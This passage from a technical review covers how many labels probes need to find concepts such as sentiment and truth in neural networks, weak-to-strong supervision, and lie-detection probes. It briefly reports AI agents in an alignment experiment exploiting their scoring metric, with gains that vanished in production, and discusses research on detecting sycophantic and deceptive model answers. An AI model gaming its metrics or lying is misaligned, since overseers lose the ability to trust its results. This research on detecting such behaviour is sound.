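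The average difference pointed almost the same way for new events as for the ones used to find it, with a cosine of 0.95 to 0.98. But this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. Both results can hold because averaging cancels whatever varies between pairs. If the shared direction accounts for a fifth of each difference's squared length and the rest is unrelated from pair to pair, averaging 33 pairs gives a cosine of 0.94.

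Some of the remainder came from specific wording, and some followed a pattern. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still tell better than chance which tone or audience a difference came from. Two dimensions accounted for at least 90% of the variation between the average remainders for the four tones, and the same was true for the four audiences. So in formal text, for instance, favourable and unfavourable reviews also differ along a second direction, which casual text does not share and which averaging over all tones hides.

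While Llama wrote, the researchers also added directions for tone at right angles to the shared sentiment direction. This changed the tone as intended in most comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested sentiment. One direction therefore summarises well what favourable texts have in common, but it does not fully describe how these models represent sentiment. The evidence comes from short synthetic texts, so the proportions could differ in ordinary reviews.

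Representing other concepts may require a curved surface. Suppose a model placed the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. No single direction would preserve the order of the whole cycle. A direction through Monday, for example, would give Tuesday and Sunday the same value. Two directions would preserve the order, but patching only one of them could move the vector off the circle. On a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 41% further from the centre than any day. Grant and colleagues use the same geometry to show that patching one coordinate can create unnatural activation vectors. Testing such a concept would require moving the vector around the circle and checking whether the model's answers changed to match.

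### The sentiment direction and the sentiment neuron

The evidence for the direction is stronger than the evidence for the neuron on these four properties. The comparison is loose because the neuron comes from an LSTM and the direction from transformers.

| Property | Sentiment neuron | Sentiment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Largely: 88.5% on the Treebank, against 91.8% for all units | Partly tested: 78% to 89% accurate on words with extreme values |
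| Exclusive | No: the other units reach 91.9% | Probably not: differences that depend on tone remain without it |
| Selective | Barely tested | Clear at extreme values, but few other concepts varied |
| Used | Yes, but only about ten generated samples | Yes: removing it lowers accuracy from 100% to 62% |

The direction's main advantage over the single neuron is the evidence that the model uses it. Its exclusivity is uncertain because Tigges and colleagues did not train a new probe after removing it. Without the direction, the model still did better than guessing, which suggests that some usable information remained. Selectivity is the least certain property for both the direction and the neuron.

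A single neuron is still easier to specify than a direction. It takes a layer, an index and a sign, while a direction in GPT-2 Small takes 768 weights. Anyone with the same model can find the neuron again, which let Donnelly and Roegiest retest the one that Radford's team had reported. A direction is as easy to retest only if its discoverers publish the weights, since a new probe may find a slightly different one.

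A neuron exists before anyone chooses labels, so people can use labels to select it but cannot adjust its weights to fit them. If it predicts a concept well on new data, that is evidence about how training arranged the network as well as what information the layer contains. Intervening on a neuron is also simple because it only requires setting one number, although an extreme value can push the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

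## How does a concept's placement change the number of labels needed to find it?

A concept that sits on one unit can take fewer labels to find, but only if the learning method favours single units. If the method treats all directions alike, the number of labels depends on how far apart the concept pushes the activation vectors and how much the vectors vary for other reasons.

### Searching the units one at a time

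If 4,096 units sorted reviews at random, like coin tosses, about four would look like perfect sentiment detectors on 11 labelled reviews, as calculated earlier. With d units and n labels, the expected number of these lucky matches is

2d / 2ⁿ

Each further label halves the number of units expected to pass by chance, so it is two with 12 labels and below 0.01 with 20. The search needs a few more labels if the threshold can also vary. With six favourable and six unfavourable reviews, a unit then passes whenever all its values for one group are above all its values for the other. This happens by chance with probability 2 in 924, so about nine units are expected to pass. With 20 labels, the expected number is 0.04.

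The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of units. Doubling the number of units requires only one more label, so a layer with 256 times as many units, about a million, would need eight more.

A real concept unit also makes mistakes, so finding it takes more labels. The sentiment neuron alone was right on 88.5% of Treebank sentences, so it would match 12 out of 12 labels only 23% of the time. If it matched 11, about 26 units with random outputs would do at least as well. With 30 labels, it would typically match about 27, and the expected number of random-output units doing as well drops to 0.03. In the actual model, picking the wrong unit may matter less than this suggests, because many other units carry some information about sentiment.

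*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, by Ng (2004), proves a similar result for probes that combine several units. It concerns logistic regression with an L1 penalty, the method Radford's team used. The theorem assumes that

- every unit's value lies between −1 and 1, as the sentiment model's did after squeezing
- some good classifier uses only r of the d units, with no weight larger than K
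- the learner sets aside some labels to choose the strength of the penalty.

The probe's log loss (its error measured on predicted probabilities) will then, with probability 1 − δ, be within ε of that classifier's, given a number of labels of order

log d × (a polynomial in r, K, 1/ε and log 1/δ)

The proof resembles the unit search. Infinitely many probes have absolute weights that add up to at most B, but many of them give almost the same outputs, so a list of roughly (2d + 1) to the power B²/ε² probes is enough to approximate them all to within ε on a given sample. For any one probe on the list, the chance that its loss on the labelled examples is misleading falls exponentially with the number of labels. To keep that chance low across the whole list, the number of labels must grow with the logarithm of the list's length, and so with log d. The formula shows how slowly the requirement grows,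 but the constants in the proof are far too large for it to predict a figure such as 11 labels.

### Learners that ignore the axes

A linear probe on 4,096 units can fit any 12 labels, even random ones, as long as the activation vectors are linearly independent, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the probe has found the concept. Whether it has depends on which of the many fitting directions the learning algorithm selects.

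A *rotation-invariant* learner makes the same predictions when all the training and test inputs are rotated together. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotation-invariant because rotating the weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. Other rotation-invariant learners include support vector machines with the usual kernels, the perceptron, classifiers that use the difference between class averages, and neural networks trained by plain gradient descent from symmetric random weights. Regression with an L1 penalty and decision trees that split on one unit at a time are not rotation-invariant.

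Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant learner, some problem exists in which the label depends only on whether unit 1 exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs a number of labels of order

d / ε

to get its error rate down to ε reliably (for ε below 1/8 and a failure probability below 1/100). The proof starts from a standard result. Linear classifiers in d dimensions are so flexible that, for any learner, some distribution of inputs and some linear rule require about d/ε labels. That rule may depend on a diagonal direction. Now rotate all the inputs so that this direction becomes the axis of unit 1. The label then depends on unit 1 alone, which ought to make the problem easy. But a rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it still needs the same number of labels.

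This worst-case result guarantees that some single-unit problem is hard for these learners, but finding sentiment in a particular network may not be. Ng notes that support vector machines can succeed in very many dimensions if the gap between the classes is wide relative to the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant units do harm by increasing that spread.

The effect also appears in ordinary simulated data. With 100 labelled examples and one relevant input, the error of L1 regression stayed very low as the total number of inputs rose to 1,000, while the error of L2 regression quickly approached 50%. L1 was also clearly more accurate when three inputs mattered, and when every input mattered but each was half as important as the one before.

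### Noisy labels prolong the gap

With clean labels, a rotation-invariant learner can catch up once it has as many examples as dimensions, since a linear rule then has no freedom left. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, showed that noise prevents this. In their problem the label is the value of one of d inputs plus random noise of variance σ². After n examples, where n is a multiple of d, the expected squared error of any rotation-invariant learner exceeds the unavoidable error by at least

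(d − 1)/d × σ² / (σ² + n/d)

Always predicting zero gives a score of 1 on this scale. With 4,096 inputs and σ² = 1, the bound is 0.5 after 4,096 labels and still 0.09 after 40,960.

The proof uses the fact that a rotation-invariant learner does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so its error on the original equals its average error over all rotations. That average cannot be lower than the error of the best possible strategy when the rotation is unknown, and that strategy must treat every direction as equally likely to be the right one.

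A simple change to gradient descent avoids the bound. Warmuth and colleagues replaced each weight wᵢ with a product uᵢvᵢ and trained the two factors, starting them all at the same small value. The gradient for uᵢ is the gradient for wᵢ multiplied by vᵢ, so larger weights change faster. The relevant weight grows while the others stay close to zero, as long as training stops before the model starts to fit the noise.

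However, a training method that depends on the axes doesn't necessarily take advantage of a well-placed unit. Adam isn't rotation-invariant, but in the same kind of problem its path curved away from solutions that use few inputs, and it learned the noise before the signal. A probe trained with Adam may therefore make worse use of such a unit than one trained with plain gradient descent.

Labels can be noisy even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 70% of readers would call a review favourable. A label from one reader is a yes or a no, and it conceals the 70%. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, analysed labels drawn in this way. They assumed that the inputs follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction, that s of the d inputs affect the label, and that there are more examples than inputs. If the learner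 received the exact probabilities, even a rotation-invariant method could recover the true weights perfectly. With yes-or-no labels, its log loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

(d − 1) / n

whereas the method with products of weights gets this down to the order of s log d / n. For one relevant unit among 4,096, the ratio is about 490, ignoring constants that the result leaves open. The labels in this analysis are very noisy, however. They agree with the more probable answer only about two thirds of the time, and most reviews are less ambiguous than that.

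### What makes a direction easy to find

The lower bounds apply to problems in which irrelevant variation fills every dimension and is about as strong as the signal. The simplest rotation-invariant learner illustrates how much these conditions matter. It uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction.

Let favourable reviews centre on a point at distance m from the origin and unfavourable ones on the opposite point. Each of D dimensions adds independent noise with standard deviation s. The learner receives n labelled reviews, half of each kind. Half the difference between the averages is then the true direction, with length m, plus a random error of about s/√n in each dimension. The squared lengths add up to about m² + Ds²/n. When this direction scores a new review, the average score is about m² for a favourable one and −m² for an unfavourable one, and the noise in the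 score is s times the direction's length. The accuracy is therefore about

Φ( m² / (s √(m² + Ds²/n)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When m/s = 2, accuracy would be 97.7% if the direction were known exactly. With 12 labels, it is 95% if there are 20 noisy dimensions but only about 58% if there are 4,096. Reaching 95% with 4,096 noisy dimensions would take about 2,100 labels. When the noise term dominates, the number of labels needed is proportional to D(s/m)⁴, so doubling the concept's strength divides it by about 16, while halving the number of noisy dimensions only about halves it. With m/s = 6, 12 labels give 97% accuracy even with 4,096 noisy dimensions.

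The formula contains only lengths, which a rotation does not change, so the result is the same whether the concept lies on one unit or on a diagonal across all of them.

It also suggests adding examples of the common class when the other class is rare. With n₊ favourable and n₋ unfavourable reviews, 1/n becomes (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)/4. If there are five of each, adding unlimited unfavourable reviews can at most halve this term, which is as good as doubling both classes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested various probes for spam and for dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the five best spam probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 positive examples, it made no difference. Larger models generally, though not consistently, needed fewer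 positive examples, as one would expect if they represent spam along a stronger direction.

### The geometry of few-shot learning

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a more general version of this calculation. It applies to a learner that averages k examples of each concept and assigns a new example to the nearer average. For concept a, the chance of an error is 1 − Φ(SNR), where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio. Its main terms are

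SNR = ½ (signal + bias/k) / √(1/(Dk) + overlap_b/k + overlap_a)

- *Signal* is the squared distance between the centres of the two concepts, relative to the spread of examples around a's centre.
- *Bias* is positive if the other concept's examples are more spread out and negative if a's are.
- *D* is the effective number of dimensions over which a's examples spread.
- *Overlap* is how far each concept's spread lies along the line between the centres.

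More examples shrink every term that contains k, but they can't remove overlap_a, the variation in concept a along the direction that separates the two concepts.

The theory also predicts that more dimensions reduce errors, because Sorscher and colleagues hold the total noise constant and spread it more thinly. Adding dimensions had the opposite effect in the calculation above because each one brought noise of its own. If the noise in the 20-dimensional example were spread over 80 dimensions, each would have half the standard deviation, and accuracy with 12 labels would rise from 95% to over 99.9%. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* gives a fuller formula, with a term for overlap between the two concepts' noise. When noise is equal in all directions, this formula matches the simpler one for class averages apart from a small correction.

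To test the theory, Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 kinds of image and tested whether it could distinguish pairs drawn from 1,000 new kinds, such as coatis and numbats. The nearest-average rule was right 98.6% of the time with five images of each kind, and 92.0% with one. The rule scored between about 50% and 65% when applied to raw pixels or to an untrained network. Other common learning rules did no better with so few examples. Because the nearest-average rule depends only on distances, it cannot benefit from a concept having its own unit. A pretrained network can therefore make concepts learnable from a handful of labels whether or not each concept has its own unit. However, telling two random kinds of object apart is easier than many tasks, because most pairs differ in several ways.

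Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) later found, in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, that the formula also closely predicted how often four kinds of network would fail on visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Differences in signal explained most of the variation between types of rule.

A model that performs well with many labels may perform poorly with few. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, trained 400 small models on artificial data from a known process with four hidden states. Among models that predicted almost equally well after full training, performance varied widely when a new readout learned from only six trials. The models with extra, irrelevant internal dynamics did worse because the readout had to divide the same few observations among more states.

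### One data set, two learners

Suppose the concept is on one of 4,096 units, with m/s = 2 and equal noise on every unit, and two learners get the same 12 labels. The class-average learner uses the difference between the class averages on all units, while the unit-search learner uses only the unit where that difference is largest.

| Learner | Concept on one unit | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
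| All units | 58% | 58% |
| Unit with the largest difference | 98% | About 50% |

On the concept's own unit, half the difference between the averages is about 2, in units of s. On the other 4,095 units it is noise of about 0.29, and the largest of these values is usually little more than 1. The second learner therefore picks the right unit more than 99% of the time. A random rotation spreads the concept across the units, leaving each with a signal of about 0.03, so the largest difference comes from noise.

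Aligning a concept with a single unit reduces the number of labels needed only for a learner that favours single units, and that learner does worse than one without this preference when the concept isn't aligned. Both kinds of learner need fewer labels when the concept's direction is strong and there are few noisy dimensions. With 20 noisy dimensions instead of 4,096, the first learner already reaches 95%, and perfect alignment could add less than three points.

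Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They trained L1 and L2 regressions on inputs that each carried one factor and on linear mixtures of those inputs. L1 on the unmixed inputs generalized better than the other three combinations when only 5% of the factors mattered and there were very few examples. With many examples, all four performed alike. Limiting a probe to a few units reduces overfitting, but on mixed inputs it may also rule out the correct solution.

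### Rotating the sentiment model

The 11-label classifier could have succeeded because a single unit tracked the concept well, or because the concept's direction was strong enough for almost any learner to find. L1 outperformed L2 in the original few-label experiments, which suggests that alignment with individual units helped but doesn't show how much.

Applying the same random rotation to the 4,096 final cell values of every labelled review would separate the two explanations. The experiment would compare four curves of accuracy against number of labels, for classifiers with L1 and L2 penalties before and after the rotation. The two L2 curves should coincide, which checks that the experiment works. The gap between the two L1 curves, measured in labels, is the number of labels saved by having the concept aligned with a single neuron. If the L1 classifier still reached the original accuracy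 with 11 labels after the rotation, the single neuron would be irrelevant to the original result, but if it needed hundreds, the neuron's position would explain most of that result.

This test complements the earlier proposal to repeat the 11-label experiment without the sentiment unit. Deleting the unit removes information as well as alignment, while a rotation like the one that removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors preserves all the information.

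Researchers have run such a control on ordinary tables of data, where each column has its own meaning, such as age or weight. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that decision trees usually do better than neural networks on these tables but did worse after random rotations, because their advantage depended on the original columns.

Rescaling the data can make a learner depend on the axes. In *RoFE*, Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a pretrained model for tables that rescales every column to the same variance. They gave it image representations in coordinates ordered from the most to the least variable. The rescaling inflated the least variable directions, which were mostly noise, until all labelled examples were equally far apart regardless of class. Applying a random rotation before the rescaling evened out the columns' variances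 and avoided the problem. The rotation raised average AUROC on 24 image tasks from 72.0 to 74.8 with 25 labels per class, but made no difference with all available labels. In the sentiment experiment, any rescaling of individual units should therefore come before the rotation. Otherwise the L2 curve could move too, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of alignment.

### Do sparse autoencoders supply better axes?

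When a model's neurons don't match its concepts, the features of a sparse autoencoder might. An L1 probe on those features should then need fewer labels to find a concept than an L2 probe on the activation vector.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They recorded the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. For the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, they trained an L1 probe on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with L2 logistic regression and four other standard methods trained on the original vectors.

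To avoid overstating the performance of SAE probes by picking the best one on test results, the researchers imagined someone who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not improve the final test score on average at any training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples. It also did not help when one class was rare. To test noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then also too unreliable for choosing a method, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no meaningful advantage.

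SAE probes did win on some tasks, but on fewer when the standard probes could use the same text. SAE probes that used the whole text won on 19.6% of 60 tasks against standard probes that saw only the last token, but on only 8.7% when the standard probes could also use the whole text. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites differences like this to explain why other studies report more favourable results. Those studies also differ in how they choose features and train classifiers.

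One explanation for the failure is that the features match the concepts poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known true features. Logistic probes trained on the activation vectors recovered these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes had more than a million labelled examples, so the gap reflects how imperfect the SAE's features were but does not measure how many labels a good set of features would save.

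The number of candidate features matters less. The largest SAE had about a million features and the smallest about 16,000, so searching the largest would take roughly six more labels if features behaved like independent coin tosses. Most features are zero on most inputs, so the actual difference will not be exactly six. With very few labels, a feature can still match by chance. To reduce this risk, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes pairing each feature with an artificial copy that has no connection to the labels, and accepting only features that clearly outperform such copies.

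*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compared single SAE features with single coordinates from a simpler decomposition that involved no sparse training, using 600 labelled texts to pick one of each for every class. On new texts, the SAE features detected the labels no better than the simpler coordinates. The comparison is not exact because the two pools of candidates differed in size.

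Even good axes might have helped little in these tasks. If most of the 113 concepts already lie along strong directions, an ordinary L2 probe finds them quickly and leaves little room for improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Artificial data could settle this, because researchers can set a concept's strength and the number of noisy dimensions. They could give an L1 probe the true features and an L2 probe the raw vectors, then train both on the same dozen labels.

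## What evidence supports a claim that a concept can be elicited with few or weak labels?

A dozen correct labels can be enough to find a concept if its direction is strong and the goal is only to read it with a probe. People who supervise a model more capable than themselves face a harder task. Some of their labels will be wrong, and they will usually want to *fine-tune* the model (train its weights further) rather than fit a separate probe. Burns and colleagues tested this situation in 2023.

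### Training on a weaker model's labels

They first fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels for a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do (the ceiling). Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

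PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

One way to test weak labels is to measure how much of the accuracy gap between a weak supervisor and a student trained on correct labels is closed when the student trains on the supervisor's labels instead. This share, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if weak labels work as well as correct ones. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled photographs to train a linear probe on a newer model. The probe reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so the weak labels recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%.

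The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. When predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though on some tasks it helped little or even did harm.

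These students learned from thousands of weak labels, so the results don't show what a model can do with only a few. A smaller test in the same work put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning. They did worse when a weak model supplied the five labels. The pretraining text probably included similar tasks, so five examples may seem more effective than they would be for a task nobody has written about. The photograph experiment avoids this problem because the newer model had never seen a class label before the probe was trained.

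### Salience

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work when the concept is already *salient* to the student model, but they list how to define salience well as an open question. In one test, which follows the logic of the sentiment neuron, they trained students to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without the preference labels, and then fine-tuned them on weak labels. Recovery on the preference task rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

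On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels to read the answer from the student's final layer averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for fine-tuning the student on the same labels. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78%, so fine-tuning on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read linearly.

Mediocre probe accuracy on the original model is weak evidence that fine-tuning will fail. Neuron findings also have limited value for predicting how fine-tuning will turn out, because fine-tuning changes the representation that the neuron belongs to.

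A student model that outperforms its supervisor may not have known the concept beforehand. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other advantages that theorists have proposed, including stronger regularization and early stopping, either of which can keep a student from learning its supervisor's mistakes.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

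If a learner weights each direction by its average product with the label, random labelling errors shorten the direction it learns without turning it. Suppose a labeller gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random. If right answers and labels are both coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, their product averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 when every label is correct. The learner therefore gives the truth direction 80% of its usual weight, while unrelated directions still average out towards zero. To find the truth direction as clearly as before, it needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, it needs about six times as many.

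Suppose the labeller gets 10% of the labels wrong because they believe certain popular myths. If the model represents what this person believes, the direction for those beliefs matches all the labels, while the direction for truth matches only 90% of them. More labels from this person would make it clearer that the belief direction fits better, even though it is the wrong one.

Burns and colleagues compared random label errors with errors the student could reproduce, holding label accuracy equal. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than their labels. In another experiment, the supervisor was a probe that read only some of the student's own units, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. That student hardly improved on its supervisor. In the most extreme version, they put the supervisor's answer into every prompt. Average recovery then fell from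 about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but their pretraining had not taught them to predict a small model's errors. The researchers point out that a model trained on human writing, however, may be very good at predicting people's mistakes. Wentworth's argument for eliciting human values from poor data has the same weakness.

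### Which errors can a student copy?

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about linear readouts. A student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that the student's own main directions can express. In their example, the right answer y follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the weak model has only a noisy version of it:

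q = √0.6 · y + √0.4 · z

where z is unrelated noise, also with variance 1. The weak model's best prediction is √0.6 · q = 0.6y + 0.49z, which has a mean squared error of 0.4. The strong model represents y exactly but has no direction for z. It can memorize the values of z in its training examples, using its many noisy dimensions, but this does not carry over to new ones. On new inputs it predicts 0.6y, and its error is 0.16.

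If the strong model also had a clean direction for z, it would learn 0.6y + 0.49z and copy the full error of 0.4. Representing more concepts can therefore make a strong model worse at learning from a weak supervisor, even though it represents y perfectly in both cases.

Xue and colleagues used the theorem to derive a measure of the overlap between what the weak model cannot express and what the strong model can. In experiments on molecules and on five language tasks, including sentiment in Amazon reviews, the measure correlated strongly with the strong model's error after training on the weak model's labels. For three of the language tasks, they fine-tuned a whole language model on labels from 28 smaller ones. Computing the measure requires no task labels, so it is useful for ranking weak models as supervisors. But this also means its value is the same for every concept labeled on the same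 texts, so it cannot be used to tell which concepts are easier to elicit.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that unlabelled data cannot supply some of the missing information. They describe two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and students, but different right answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 larger than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 smaller in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which situation holds, but a few trusted labels can. With m supervisors, at most m − 1 unknown quantities determine how much weight each should get, however many dimensions the student has. Trusted labels may therefore be more useful for choosing between supervisors than for training the student. The proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, which includes many probes but not fully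 fine-tuned networks.

### Two concepts that fit the same labels

The strength of a concept and the length of training also affect what a student learns. Suppose a model has one unit for the right answer, y, and another for what the supervisor believes, b, each equal to +1 or −1 times a fixed strength:

unit 1 = a · y  
unit 2 = c · b

The supervisor is right 90% of the time and labels every question with b. To keep the example simple, fine-tuning changes only the two weights that read these units, starting from zero. The first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its unit's average product with the label, which is 0.8a for unit 1 and c for unit 2. The model's output is then proportional to

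0.8a² · y + c² · b

If a and c are both 1, the second term is larger, and the model repeats the supervisor's mistakes. If a is 2 and c is 1, the first term is 3.2 times the second, and the model gives the right answer even where its labels were wrong. With enough further training, the model will repeat the mistakes in this case too, because only b fits the other 10% of the labels.

Unit 1 is a perfect truth neuron in both versions, and a probe trained on correct answers would score 100% on new questions. We can't predict from these results which concept the fine-tuned model will follow, because that depends on how strong the rival concept is and when training stops.

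With ten labels, there is a 35% chance that the supervisor made no mistakes, in which case the labels cannot distinguish the truth from what the supervisor believes. With 50 labels, that chance falls to 0.5%, but every label that distinguishes the two matches the supervisor's belief, not the truth.

Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it had trained on every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery on the language tasks by about 15 points, but finding that point required correct labels.

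### Can better training methods close the gap?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment that tested improved training methods with a strong model of 4 billion parameters and a weak one of 0.5 billion. Two researchers spent a week refining earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat data set. Claude agents then recovered 97% after working for a total of 800 hours.

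Such a score shows that weak labels were nearly enough for that model and data set. It is weaker evidence about other cases, because the agents could check their progress against the score they were trying to raise. In its technical account, Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in unforeseen ways, and it calls overfitting to the metric a central difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

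*Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which weak labels to trust, because student models tend to inherit their teacher's systematic mistakes and confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the data change.

### Does the truth have a direction of its own?

Truth is a harder test than sentiment because a model may represent both what is true and what a particular person would say. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. A linear probe trained on Alice's answers still found the right answers in Bob's prompts, even though the model's output was wrong. A probe trained on Bob's answers also found his answers in Alice's prompts. Probes could therefore find both concepts in either context, and the training labels determined which one they found. Probes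 trained only on easy questions were just slightly less accurate on hard ones, so correct labels for easy cases can help with cases that people cannot judge.

A few labels can produce strong results on truth too. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes its direction from fifty labelled examples. *Rift* (2026) uses even fewer, training probes on honest and false answers about 12 facts on one topic, such as geography. These probes perfectly separated lies from honest answers on two other topics. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template instead of anything about deception.

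Negation can also reveal that a probe is tracking something other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of the statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above the true ones. A direction that tracks whether words are associated would produce this result, since "Paris" and "France" are also associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well.

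Other tests rule out the simplest alternative explanations, such as a probe relying only on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes published in 2023 with classifiers that see only the wording. When trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated statements about translations, the wording classifiers had an accuracy of 0.50, while the probes reached 0.96 and 0.99 in two sizes of Llama 2. But when the probes were trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller, their accuracy was 0.07 in the smaller model and 0.55 in the larger one. This difference between the models fits a hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

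### From false statements to lies

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran one of the broadest transfer tests. They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 1,200 labelled statements for each of four kinds of truth, such as definitions and facts about fictional worlds, and 4,000 for a fifth kind, ethics. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others, but the probes scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lie, where guessing would score 0.5.

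In the first kind, the model sycophantically gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 on this set and a probe for honesty near 1, so a score of 0.55 suggests the probes tracked neither cleanly.

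A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on every one, so a direction that worked for all of them existed, and the earlier failures came from the choice of labels. Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from the angle between two probes, once they gave more weight to dimensions along which the test data varied. But calculating that angle requires a probe for the new kind of lie, and training that probe requires labels.

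Later training can also change how well a probe generalizes. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, compared with 0.62 in the chat version of the larger model and 0.59 in that of the smaller.

The same difficulty arises in work on deception, even with much more data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. On the part built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger gain requires knowing in advance which type to look for. The choice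 of instructions used to produce the honest and deceptive training examples explained 71% of the variation in performance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and also treats the makeup of their training data as the main difference between them.

Detecting a lie and changing a model's behaviour can require different directions. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for right answers, while the general direction slightly reduced it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar difference between detection and control.

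### When another concept is stronger

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that use no labels for the target task. Some find a direction that separates contradictory answers. Others train a probe on correct labels for a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers, and rely on the probe carrying over to the target task.

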